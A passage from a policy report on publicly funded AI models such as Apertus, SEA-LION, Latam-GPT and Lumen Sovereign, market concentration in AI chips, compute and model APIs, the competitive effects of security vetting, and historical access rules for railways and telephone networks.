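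*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American policy centre. Under the proposal, the government would own and run its own AI supply, from data centres to models. The centre expects private contractors to lower their prices once the government can build for itself. This is a plausible forecast, but it concerns the prices the government pays, not those start-ups pay.

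Public compute alone is not a public option for models, and neither is a government purchase. A user with plenty of GPU-hours may have no suitable model to run. Britain's £180 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Programme pays companies to develop technology for public bodies, and the companies keep the intellectual property, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. The armed forces may get a better tool, but a hospital or start-up gets no right to use it.

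A model can also be governed by its users. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. She found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share, such as clear membership, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that fit the offence. Most people affected by the rules can help change them, which is the feature that best distinguishes these communities from a company or a regulator. A ministry could pay for a model and give it away without consulting its users. Users cannot deplete a model's weights as they can a fishery, but somebody still has to host the model and maintain its data, and a project can fail if everyone leaves that work to others.

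### Four projects

Switzerland's Apertus, Singapore's SEA-LION, Latin America's Latam-GPT and Britain's Lumen Sovereign all rely on public support, but they have little else in common.

| | Apertus | SEA-LION | Latam-GPT | Lumen Sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main support | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | Singapore's government | A regional development bank and Chile's national AI centre | Free public compute for a private company |
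| Compute | Public supercomputer | Mainly commercial machines | Amazon's cloud, for the first version | Public supercomputer |
| Starting point | Trained from scratch | Recent versions adapt Meta, Google and Alibaba models | Meta's Llama 3.1 | An existing design that the company has not named |
| Terms | Apache 2.0 licence, with code and data methods published | Free weights, with terms that depend on the base model | Free weights | No free release announced |
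| Who decides on changes | The Swiss institutions | AI Singapore | Chile's AI centre, with regional partners | The company, advised by large customers |

Apertus is the most open of the four. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, leaving out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. In the developers' own general tests, the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released 14 months earlier. It would not find software flaws as Mythos does, but at 4 bits per parameter it takes up 35 gigabytes, so the hospital could run it on a single H100 and keep patient records in the building.

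AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023 to handle languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. It then switched to further training of other developers' models, first Meta's Llama, then Google's Gemma and, by late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. This let a programme with a budget of S$70 million (about US$52 million) benefit from far more expensive training runs. It also made AI Singapore dependent on companies that may stop publishing weights, and AI Singapore cannot inspect all the data used to train the models it adapts. The adapted models generally beat the ones they started from on AI Singapore's own tests of regional languages. Those results are weaker evidence than an outside test, but the Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat found SEA-LION useful enough to build their Sahabat-AI models on it.

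Chile's national AI centre launched Latam-GPT in February 2026. The model had a budget of only about $550,000, and institutions across Latin America contributed data. The centre presented it as a base on which schools, hospitals and companies could build, rather than as a rival to ChatGPT.

The British project is the hardest to call public. The start-up Cosine is training a model on Isambard-AI, where it received 500,000 GPU-hours in April. According to *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026), the government's venture fund, Sovereign AI, got an option in return to invest in Cosine's next funding round. Taxpayers would presumably have to pay for the shares. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) names BAE Systems, HSBC, BT and the Alan Turing Institute among the institutions that will help define the model's uses, security and governance. Customers will be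 able to run the model on machines with no outside connection, which would suit a bank or a weapons manufacturer. But an ordinary British start-up has no promised right to use the model and no say in its design.

Lumen Sovereign's compute does not support Cosine's description of it as a "frontier" model. A 20,000-chip training cluster would provide its 500,000 GPU-hours in 25 hours, and Apertus took roughly 6 million. Cosine can manage with less because it plans to "upcycle" a mixture-of-experts model, which normally means copying parts of a trained model to make a larger one and training it further. But Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Cosine is using its own data rather than adapting an existing open-source model. Both accounts could be true if Cosine is enlarging a model of its own. If it is starting from a foreign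 model, nobody could switch off its copy, but British customers would still rely on training that nobody in Britain had supervised.

Cosine aimed to have the model ready by the end of 2026. In late October, techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* still described it as in development, so there was no finished model to test.

Isambard also supports UK-LLM, which has a stronger claim to be a public project. It is building models from scratch for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. These languages offer commercial developers few customers. The team has used more than 500,000 GPU-hours, at least as much compute as Cosine received, to study how far models generalise from their training data instead of memorising it.

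### The gradient of publicness

Sieker and colleagues propose a way to compare such mixtures. They look at a project's public attributes (whether people can reach, inspect and reuse it), its public functions (whether it serves public goals) and public control (whether the public oversees, funds or produces it). They then set out six levels, from least to most public:

1. A company publishes a component, as Meta did with PyTorch, a software library for building models.
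2. A company runs a service with a public purpose, such as Hugging Face.
3. Public money pays for computing, as in the EU's AI factories.
4. A public or non-profit body provides a component, such as Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech.
5. A complete, fully open system relies on commercial compute. OLMo, which Ai2 trained on Google's machines, is the example.
6. The data, model and compute are all public, as with Alia, a Spanish model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

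Apertus belongs with Alia at level 6. Latam-GPT resembles level 5 because it used Amazon's cloud, but it doesn't fully meet that level because it builds on Llama, whose training data Meta never published. SEA-LION's recent versions have a similar problem. Lumen Sovereign combines level 3 compute with a private product, a combination with no obvious place on the scale.

The gradient is more useful for finding which part of a project remains private than for ranking projects. Sieker and colleagues describe level 6 systems as free from commercial dependencies, but the Barcelona and Swiss supercomputers both run on Nvidia chips. A high level also doesn't mean that anyone uses the model. The white paper notes that many open models do little for the public because nobody has deployed them in schools or hospitals.

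### Why weights and compute need each other

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that a public system can leave a gatekeeper in charge if it provides only open weights or only compute. If a government publishes a model's weights but provides no compute, people still depend on whoever owns the chips. If it provides compute but only closed models, whoever runs the public scheme decides who gets access, and the developer can still withdraw the model.

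Lovén goes further and claims that half a system can be worse than none, because powerful companies adapt to the half that exists. The essay gives no example of this, and the history of open weights suggests otherwise. Seven hosts were selling access to Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published its weights. A customer who has to choose among seven private hosts is better off than one who depends on a single developer.

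The weaker claim fits the projects well. Apertus has open weights and was trained on a public machine, but that machine was for training. People abroad can chat with Apertus through Public AI, a non-profit service that runs largely on donated compute, which donors can withdraw. Britain, by contrast, provided Cosine with compute without announcing any requirement to publish the weights. Lovén proposes tying public compute to open weights in the terms of the award, for example by giving time on a public machine only to projects that will release their models openly. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) similarly recommends linking open-source development to public compute and to institutions that will use the results.

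Cosine might refuse such a condition, since it could hardly sell a model that its customers could download for free. If it did, the government could pay for the whole project or set a weaker condition, such as free use by hospitals and universities.

### Cost

A government can afford to train a modest model. Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* reports that Britain values 160,000 GPU-hours on its AI Research Resource at £500,000, or about £3.13 an hour. At that rate, Cosine's allocation is worth £1.6 million and the compute for Apertus would have cost about £19 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. None of the four projects has attempted a frontier model, which costs far more.

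A real public option would also have to answer people's questions every day. Suppose 10 million people each received 10,000 tokens of answers a day. At the $10 per million output tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro, this would cost $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, excluding input tokens. A smaller model would cost much less to run, but the expense would recur every year, while most of the training cost is paid once. The four governments have paid for models, which is easier than guaranteeing a service, and none has promised its population anything on this scale.

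### Ageing

When Apertus was released, it performed on a par with a 14-month-old model, which supports the objection that public projects are too slow. SEA-LION's approach may answer this objection, because AI Singapore can apply its regional data and tests to a better base model when one appears. The data, tests and staff remain useful much longer than any particular set of weights.

This approach suits a country that mainly wants a model that is good at Thai or Indonesian. It is less useful to a country that wants to know exactly what went into its model, which is the main reason to train from scratch, as the Swiss did. Such a country has to accept an older model or pay for a new training run every year or two.

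### Political control

A government that pays for a model can press its developers to change the model's answers, and a later government can end the funding. American researchers have already seen their government withdraw research money quickly. Sieker and colleagues note that Mozilla, which supports public AI, warned against depending too heavily on the state.

Publishing the weights limits both dangers. If the Swiss government turned against Apertus, anyone with a copy could keep using it, and researchers could compare a suspicious new version with the old one. A chatbot that ran only on a ministry's servers would offer neither protection, and the ministry might also be able to read users' questions.

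Favouritism is the more immediate risk in Britain. Lovén observes that national AI programmes tend to concentrate their purchases on a few "national champions". Sovereign AI can give one start-up as many as 1 million GPU-hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. A fund has to pick companies, and once it holds shares in one, the government has a financial reason to buy from that company. Published criteria and open competition for contracts would help reduce this risk.

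### Good free models

The most persuasive objection to publicly funded models is that companies already give away better ones. *AI Openness Report* (Lwin, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as a frontier-level open-weight model, and British and Swiss taxpayers did not pay for it. Kimi K3's hosts compete with closed developers, so it may restrain prices more than Apertus can.

Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national model. A Ukrainian contributor to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* defends the choice, arguing that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer". The institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* recommends that Britain build a national open-source AI lab instead of a general chatbot model.

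Most countries are better off adapting free models than training their own. A government is unlikely to lose a free model it has already adapted, but the developer may not release the next one for free, as Meta and Alibaba showed in 2026. A country therefore has reason to keep a team that could train a model if necessary, even if the team mostly adapts existing ones. Public funding is also easier to justify for work that fills gaps left by free models, such as UK-LLM's work on Cornish, than for a second-best general assistant in English.

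Even a government that wants independence needs the leading closed models for some work. In October Britain added £60 million to its Sovereign AI Fund, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package funds a biosecurity programme that will use donated access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### Sharing AI between countries

Many countries can't afford even a model like Apertus. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists three things that richer countries and companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI.

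Governments have tried sharing resources mostly within regions. EuroHPC lets researchers use supercomputers in other member states, and Latam-GPT pooled data from many countries. The United States has eased chip sales to the United Arab Emirates in return for an alliance and investment. Dennis and colleagues distinguish helping poorer countries grow or control their own technology from sharing that serves the giver's foreign policy, and the US deal seems to fit the second category.

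Access to finished systems has spread furthest, largely without treaties. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, so a formal scheme might add little. But users can lose commercial access, as foreign users of Claude did in June. Open-weight models from China, Switzerland and Singapore avoid that problem but are easier to misuse, which is one of GovAI's concerns about sharing.

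Countries have hardly begun to share the money made from AI. Possible methods include cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global development fund. Britain's option to invest in Cosine is a small domestic version, which would benefit British taxpayers but not people in poorer countries. A larger scheme would need the United States or China to give up revenue from companies they regard as strategic assets. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a donor could use the payments to force policies on the recipients.

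One recommendation is to start with basic digital infrastructure and with applications that serve development goals, which carry little security risk. A clinic without a reliable internet connection would benefit more from this infrastructure than from an account with the best model.

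## Market concentration and the effect of security limits on it

A public supercomputer or model matters most to people who have few private suppliers to choose from. The number of suppliers varies between layers of the industry. A start-up can buy from several model developers, but one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### Shares at each layer

*Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (OECD, 2025) collects market shares for the physical layers, in broad bands instead of exact figures. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, did not check whether each row is a market in the legal sense.

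| Layer | Leading suppliers | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print advanced chips | ASML | Over 80% |
| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | TSMC | Over 80% |
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia | Over 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 60% together |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Over 60% together |

Nvidia's figure covers only GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. Its share of all AI chips is lower because Google and Amazon design their own.

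Suppliers of training data are far more numerous. Cen and colleagues counted 559 of them. Although the best-connected tenth had 71% of the business relationships, the market was about as concentrated as one with 38 equal suppliers. Cen and colleagues measured concentration by number of relationships, and they expect it would be higher if measured by revenue.

### Who owns AI compute and who uses it

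Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth.

For *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI estimates how many chips the main manufacturers have sold, then assigns them to owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by peak speed, which is only a rough guide to how much work the chip does in practice. The data leave out chips smuggled into China and count each chip when the manufacturer delivers it, which may be months before anyone switches it on. Epoch gives error ranges for many individual owners but none for the 71%, so the figure is better evidence of a trend than of an exact share.

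Ownership is a poor guide to which developer has the most compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separately estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
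| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw, and Epoch uses that figure to estimate how many chips the company has. Epoch's range for Google DeepMind is much wider because it has to guess how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as search. The two ranges overlap so much that either company could have been ahead.

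The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide at the time if new chips take three months to install, which would put the five developers' share at 38%. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running and their share was about half. The remaining compute ran workloads such as recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and open-weight models.

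Control differs from both ownership and use. When Claude runs in an Amazon data centre, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic decides what to run on them. Amazon can decline to renew the contract, but it may have no right to give the chips to somebody else before the contract ends. Lenders may have a claim on the building, and the US government can restrict who benefits from the chips. Some companies both own and rent chips. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave although it owns a huge fleet, and Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers. The ownership figures are therefore most useful for finding out who could eventually refuse to rent chips to a company, and the usage figures for finding out who can train a large model now.

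OpenAI and Anthropic may soon use a much larger share of the world's AI compute. In an illustration by Epoch, the two companies start with a combined 20%, and their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. This depends on their finding the money and chips to keep growing that fast, which is far from certain.

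### Measuring concentration among models

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a market with one dominant company scores higher than a market split equally among the same number of companies.

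The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* calls a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration. In such a market, officials presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points, though the companies can try to prove otherwise. The guidelines date from 2023, and The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration decided to keep them.

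The shares that people quote most often for models come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what US companies spent on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The remaining 12% went to Meta's Llama and a number of smaller developers. If Llama accounted for 8 of those 12 points, the index is:

40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834

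The last 4% would add at most 16 points. A score of about 2,830 is well above the US threshold and is what a market of about three and a half equal-sized companies would have. The assumption about Llama has little effect on the score, since the top three companies alone contribute 2,770 points.

At this level, even small takeovers could attract officials' attention. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, so if OpenAI, with 27% of the market, bought a developer with 2%, the index would rise by 2 × 27 × 2, or 108 points. Officials would first have to establish that model APIs for businesses are a distinct market.

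Menlo invests in Anthropic, the company it ranks first. Its figures come from a November 2025 survey of 495 American decision-makers, who reported how they divided their AI work between models. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's use and compared them with published finances. Treating Meta as Llama's only seller slightly overstates concentration, because many hosts compete to run the model.

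Another investor's survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, ranks the companies very differently and puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that a16z has invested in OpenAI and surveyed 100 executives at very large companies. The two investors' figures for OpenAI's share differ by 29 percentage points, and each investor's results favour the company it partly owns. But a 56% share alone adds 3,136 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so both surveys describe a highly concentrated market.

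Newer estimates are less tied to an investor's interests, but none measures quite the same thing. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the prices of AI models, calculates that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. The paper calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated", but it is above the current US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey of the platforms that companies mainly use to build agents. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%. Those three shares alone add about 1,770 to the index, and the remaining third of answers would almost certainly bring it above 1,800. The survey had only 162 usable answers and measured how many companies used each platform, not how much they spent.

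Payment records give a broader sample but less information about spending. The billing company Ramp found that 34.4% of its business customers paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI (The Decoder, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*). In these figures, a company that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $20 million. OpenAI was regaining ground in Ramp's data by August (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*).

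The late-2025 shares also come from a much smaller market. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts companies' spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total. Shares could have changed a lot as spending grew, but the evidence from 2026 gives no reason to think that the market's concentration index has fallen far below 1,800.

Compute ownership probably has a lower concentration score than models do. If Google has 25%, Meta 10%, and the other three hyperscalers 36% between them, the five contribute roughly 1,150 to 1,500 points, and smaller owners add a little. But a customer cannot rent from all of these owners. Meta, for instance, has no cloud business, so the university group cannot rent its chips.

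### Why so few companies

The most basic cause of concentration is fixed cost, which a company pays however much it sells. The OECD notes that a single chip-making tool can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that ASML, TSMC and Nvidia spent almost $20 billion on research and development in 2024. A new chip factory also takes years to build, by which time demand may have changed. Frontier developers must pay for research and training before they can sell anything.

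The supply of chips also makes entry harder. Much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so a customer that switches to another manufacturer's chips may have to rewrite its code. When chips are scarce, providers ration them in ways that favour big customers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, quotes a cloud company's internal complaint that scarce chips were "disproportionately used by a few large customers" with steep discounts. In 2023 a cloud company also wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods but could not sign long contracts. These documents are strong evidence because the companies wrote them for their own use.

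Vertical integration is another cause. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine. Integration can lower prices, because separate sellers of chips, cloud services and models each add a profit margin, and an integrated company can do without some of these. But an integrated company can also favour its own business when an outside developer needs the same chips. The OECD points out that this may pay even if it loses money at first, because weakening a rival raises later profits.

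Cross-investment ties the remaining independent developers to the hyperscalers. The FTC studied three such partnerships. By early 2025, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of this money was due to return to the investors as cloud spending. Anthropic, for example, agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, as much as Amazon had invested in the first round. An investor that gets its money back as revenue takes less risk than an ordinary shareholder, so a financier without a cloud business will find it hard to offer equally good terms.

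The partnerships also gave some cloud companies information about their competitors. At least one could see its partner's revenue and number of customers, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In return, the developers got discounted compute, engineering help and access to business customers. Anthropic might never have become a serious rival to OpenAI without Amazon's and Google's money, so the investments probably increased competition between models, although they also made developers more dependent on cloud companies.

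The FTC's evidence from confidential documents ends in September 2024, and its staff did not judge whether the partnerships harmed competition or broke the law. Some of the ties have since loosened. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### The natural-monopoly argument

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is a standard example, because a second set of pipes under the same street would cost a great deal and add little.

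The argument for models is similar. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and $2 to produce each million tokens. If one developer sells 1,000 trillion tokens, training adds $1 per million and the total cost is $3. If two developers each train a model and sell half as many tokens, training adds $2 and the total is $4, a third more. However, a monopolist's lower costs need not mean lower prices, since its customers could not switch to a competitor.

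Some evidence suggests that costs behave like this. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that a model with 10% higher training costs has a price only about 4% higher, which is consistent with developers spreading the expense over more users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training. A merged company could avoid some of that expense by not doing the same work twice.

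But the other half of OpenAI's compute was used to answer users' requests, and the cost of doing so rises with every customer. During a chip shortage, a company that tries to serve the whole market may also push up the rent it pays for chips. Rival research programmes do not simply repeat each other's work, because one may find a method the others missed.

Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, argue that nobody should assume consolidation is inevitable. They point to frequent innovation, investment in many developers, and open models that let a newcomer start without paying for a full training run. Amazon, Microsoft and two regulators were among the organisations that supported their work. The paper also reports a finding unfavourable to the hyperscalers, that they win an even larger share of business from AI developers than from ordinary cloud customers.

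The market leader has changed. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. This is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly in which the leader's cost advantage keeps growing. However, the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 69% to 88% over the same period, as customers moved between the three and smaller developers lost share.

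A company can also switch suppliers more easily than it can change the model behind a product it has already built. The a16z survey found that 81% of large companies used at least three families of models. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 36% of applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, used two or more models in the latest month studied. A bank with three suppliers may therefore still have a customer-service tool that stops working when one of them withdraws.

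Open models restrain prices most where they are good enough to replace a closed one. Competition among open models has increased. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter, found that two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-model use in late 2024, but a year later, no model had more than a quarter. However, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* calculates that concentration among all developers on OpenRouter, measured by spending, rose 72% between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers send a lot of routine work to cheap models but spend most of their money on a few expensive ones.

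Developers of the leading models have had room to raise prices. The Decoder reports that OpenAI increased prices by up to 92% with GPT-5.5. But they also compete for large customers. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes how Anthropic's refusal to extend discounts gave OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms. The market looks more like an oligopoly, with a few large sellers, than a monopoly, and it could become more concentrated if training costs keep rising faster than smaller developers can raise money.

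### Vetting and early access

Security limits can strengthen companies that are already large. When each customer needs approval, a well-known company has an advantage because it is easier to check than an unknown one and because an attack on it would usually do more damage. Several of the first members of Project Glasswing, for example, were among the largest technology companies. In April 2026, according to the think tank ORF Middle East, the White House blocked a plan to expand the group from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and limited compute. Scarce compute increases large companies' advantage because each new customer then competes with existing ones for chips as well as for approval.

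Anthropic has since opened applications to many more security teams, which should reduce this advantage. It is also harder to show that early access helped anyone gain market share, since a company large enough to get it might have grown anyway. A convincing study would compare security firms that got access with similar firms that applied but didn't get it.

There is better evidence that companies value early access. In the FTC's documents, one cloud company said that a "core ask" was to get a partner's models at the same time as the partner released them. At least one contract effectively stopped a developer from releasing a new model on its own API before the model was available on the partner's cloud. These terms concerned ordinary sales, not security, but they show that a delay of weeks can matter commercially. If some companies get a model first because of a security review, their competitors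 are at the same disadvantage.

A developer that decides who is safe enough to receive a model has a conflict of interest, because it can also use that decision to reward its best customers. ORF Middle East describes Project Glasswing as partly a containment strategy and partly marketing, though the flaws that Mythos found suggest that the danger was real.

### Compliance costs

Safety rules may also favour large developers because much of the cost does not depend on sales. If audits, secure buildings and legal advice cost each developer $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% for one with $50 million. The smaller company might give up on building frontier models or sell itself to a competitor.

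This argument relies on arithmetic with invented figures, not on a measured effect of AI rules. The outcome depends heavily on how a government writes the rules. If they apply only above a high compute threshold, most start-ups pay nothing, although one close to the threshold has a reason to stop growing. A start-up that uses another developer's model may even benefit if that developer has already paid for the tests. Rules that require every company in the chain to check its users would be much harder on small firms.

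### Where foreign customers go

A sudden cut-off like the one in June may reduce concentration by sending foreign customers to new suppliers. Governments were already worried about access before then. According to ORF Middle East, Germany's central bank had called for European access to Mythos, and a Singaporean minister had told parliament not to assume that the country would always get new models early.

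The growth of Chinese models is weaker evidence for this effect than it appears. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from under 2% in October 2024 to over 45% in April 2026, before the June shutdown. Price is a more likely explanation, since DeepSeek's V4 cost about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter's customers also don't represent businesses in general. Tully and colleagues found that Chinese open models handled only 1% of American companies' API use in late 2025. Showing that the shutdown itself led customers to switch would require comparing foreign and American buyers before and after June.

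Customers who switch models may not end up with more choice. Suppose the world had two equal developers, one American and one Chinese, and each government stopped its citizens from using the other country's model. The worldwide concentration index would be 5,000, but every customer would face a monopoly. ORF Middle East expects American agencies to examine foreign companies that build Chinese models into their products, as they did with Huawei's telephone equipment. A hospital that switched to a Chinese model to avoid one government's restrictions might then have trouble with its American suppliers.

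Domestic models avoid some of this risk, but few countries can afford one near the frontier. Customers are more likely to use a cheap or local model for routine work and keep paying the leading American developers for difficult tasks, so concentration would fall when measured by tokens but stay high when measured by spending.

### Whether fewer providers are easier to supervise

The case for accepting some concentration is that a government can supervise five companies more closely than 500. There are fewer sets of valuable model weights to protect from theft, and inspectors can spend longer at each company. If a few cloud companies own most of the chips, checks on their customers cover most large training runs. A government can also reach further when there are few suppliers. In 2026, one directive to Anthropic took two leading models offline worldwide, and the White House negotiated its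 safety accord with only six companies.

Reaching a company quickly does not make it safe, however. No one has compared a concentrated AI industry with a similar but less concentrated one to see which has fewer thefts or accidents. A company with few competitors may be able to spend more on security, but it may also feel less pressure to do so. A government that depends on such a company's models will hesitate to shut the company down. When many customers rely on the same model, a single flaw or outage affects all of them.

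Concentration also makes each security decision more harmful to the people it excludes. If ten developers sold equally good models, a security team rejected by one could apply to another. With only three or four at the frontier, a mistaken refusal may leave the team with no good alternative, especially if the developers all follow the same government advice. The exclusion then helps the approved companies grow, which gives them more money for compute and better models. Each step is plausible, but nobody has measured the whole cycle.

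The security benefit of having few providers also depends on which open-weight models people can download. Supervisors who watch every customer of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can still miss a criminal who runs an open-weight model on rented chips. Since such models trail the closed frontier by only months, close supervision of a few companies mainly delays criminals' access to similar capabilities. A narrow list of approved customers keeps many defenders from using the closed models to prepare during that delay, so it can weaken security as well as competition.

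## Access rules in telephone, electricity and railway networks

Governments have dealt with dependence on a few owners before. Many American farmers in the 1880s had only one railway within reach, and a century later most homes had only one local telephone company. Lawmakers sometimes broke up such companies, but more often they left the network with its owner and made rules about whom the owner had to serve, how well and at what price. Recent proposals for AI borrow from five of these tools, some of which have worked much better than others.

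### Common carriage

A common carrier has to serve anyone who will pay, on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. Ida Tarbell's *The History of the Standard Oil Company* (1904) describes what could happen without such a duty. In 1885 an Ohio railway charged George Rice, an independent oil producer, 35 cents to carry a barrel of oil. It charged Standard Oil 10 cents a barrel, and also gave Standard 25 of every 35 cents that Rice paid.

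The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to charge reasonable rates, publish them and give no customer an undue preference. Publication mattered because shippers could not object to a competitor's discount they did not know about. But in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission enforcing the act could not set future rates, and Congress did not give it that power until 1906.

A railway that owned a coal mine could put independent mines at a disadvantage even if it charged every mine the same high rate. Its own mine's payments stayed within the company, while independent mines had to pay a competitor. In 1906 Congress therefore barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

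Telegraph companies had similar duties. The Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860, which subsidised a line to San Francisco, required the operator to send messages in the order it received them, except that government messages went first. This rule was fairly easy to check because every customer wanted much the same thing.

Railway regulation eventually became too rigid. By the 1970s railways needed permission to change many of their rates or close a loss-making line, and several large ones had gone bankrupt. In 1980 Congress freed most rates but kept the duty to serve. Average rates, adjusted for inflation, then fell substantially, and the railways' finances recovered. Detailed price controls had probably done more damage than the duty to serve.

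### Interconnection

A telephone company can serve every customer who applies and still refuse to connect calls to a competitor's network. In *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025) imagine an American city in 1900 with two unconnected networks, one of which has 80% of the lines. Most newcomers would choose the larger network because they could call more people on it. The larger network could therefore take over the whole market without offering a better or cheaper service.

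Interconnection removes a larger network's advantage by letting customers of either network call customers of both. In the United States, the main rule is section 251 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996. It requires every carrier to connect with the others, directly or indirectly. An established local company must also let a competitor connect at any technically feasible point, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The connection must be at least as good as the one the company provides to itself. If the two companies cannot agree on terms, they go to compulsory arbitration.

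The equal-quality rule makes the regulator's job easier. The regulator can compare the competitor's service with the owner's, so it does not have to decide how clear a call should be or how quickly a company should repair a fault.

Section 251 also requires number portability, which lets customers keep their telephone numbers when they change company. Carriers had to upgrade their networks to provide it. Nuechterlein and Shelanski, who both worked at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) around the time it was implementing the 1996 law, consider interconnection and number portability successes.

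There may be less need for interconnection where people can easily use several services at once. In 2001 the FCC approved AOL's merger with Time Warner on the condition that AOL open its instant-messaging service to competitors. The FCC dropped the requirement two years later, partly because many people were willing to use more than one messaging service.

### Compulsory leasing

Interconnection is little help to a newcomer that cannot afford to run a wire to every house, so the Telecommunications Act of 1996 also required established companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. The most important part was the local loop, the pair of copper wires between a home and the telephone exchange. A newcomer could rent the loop, install its own equipment in the exchange and route calls through its own network. For a time, it could instead rent almost everything, including the switching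 equipment, and supply little more than marketing and billing.

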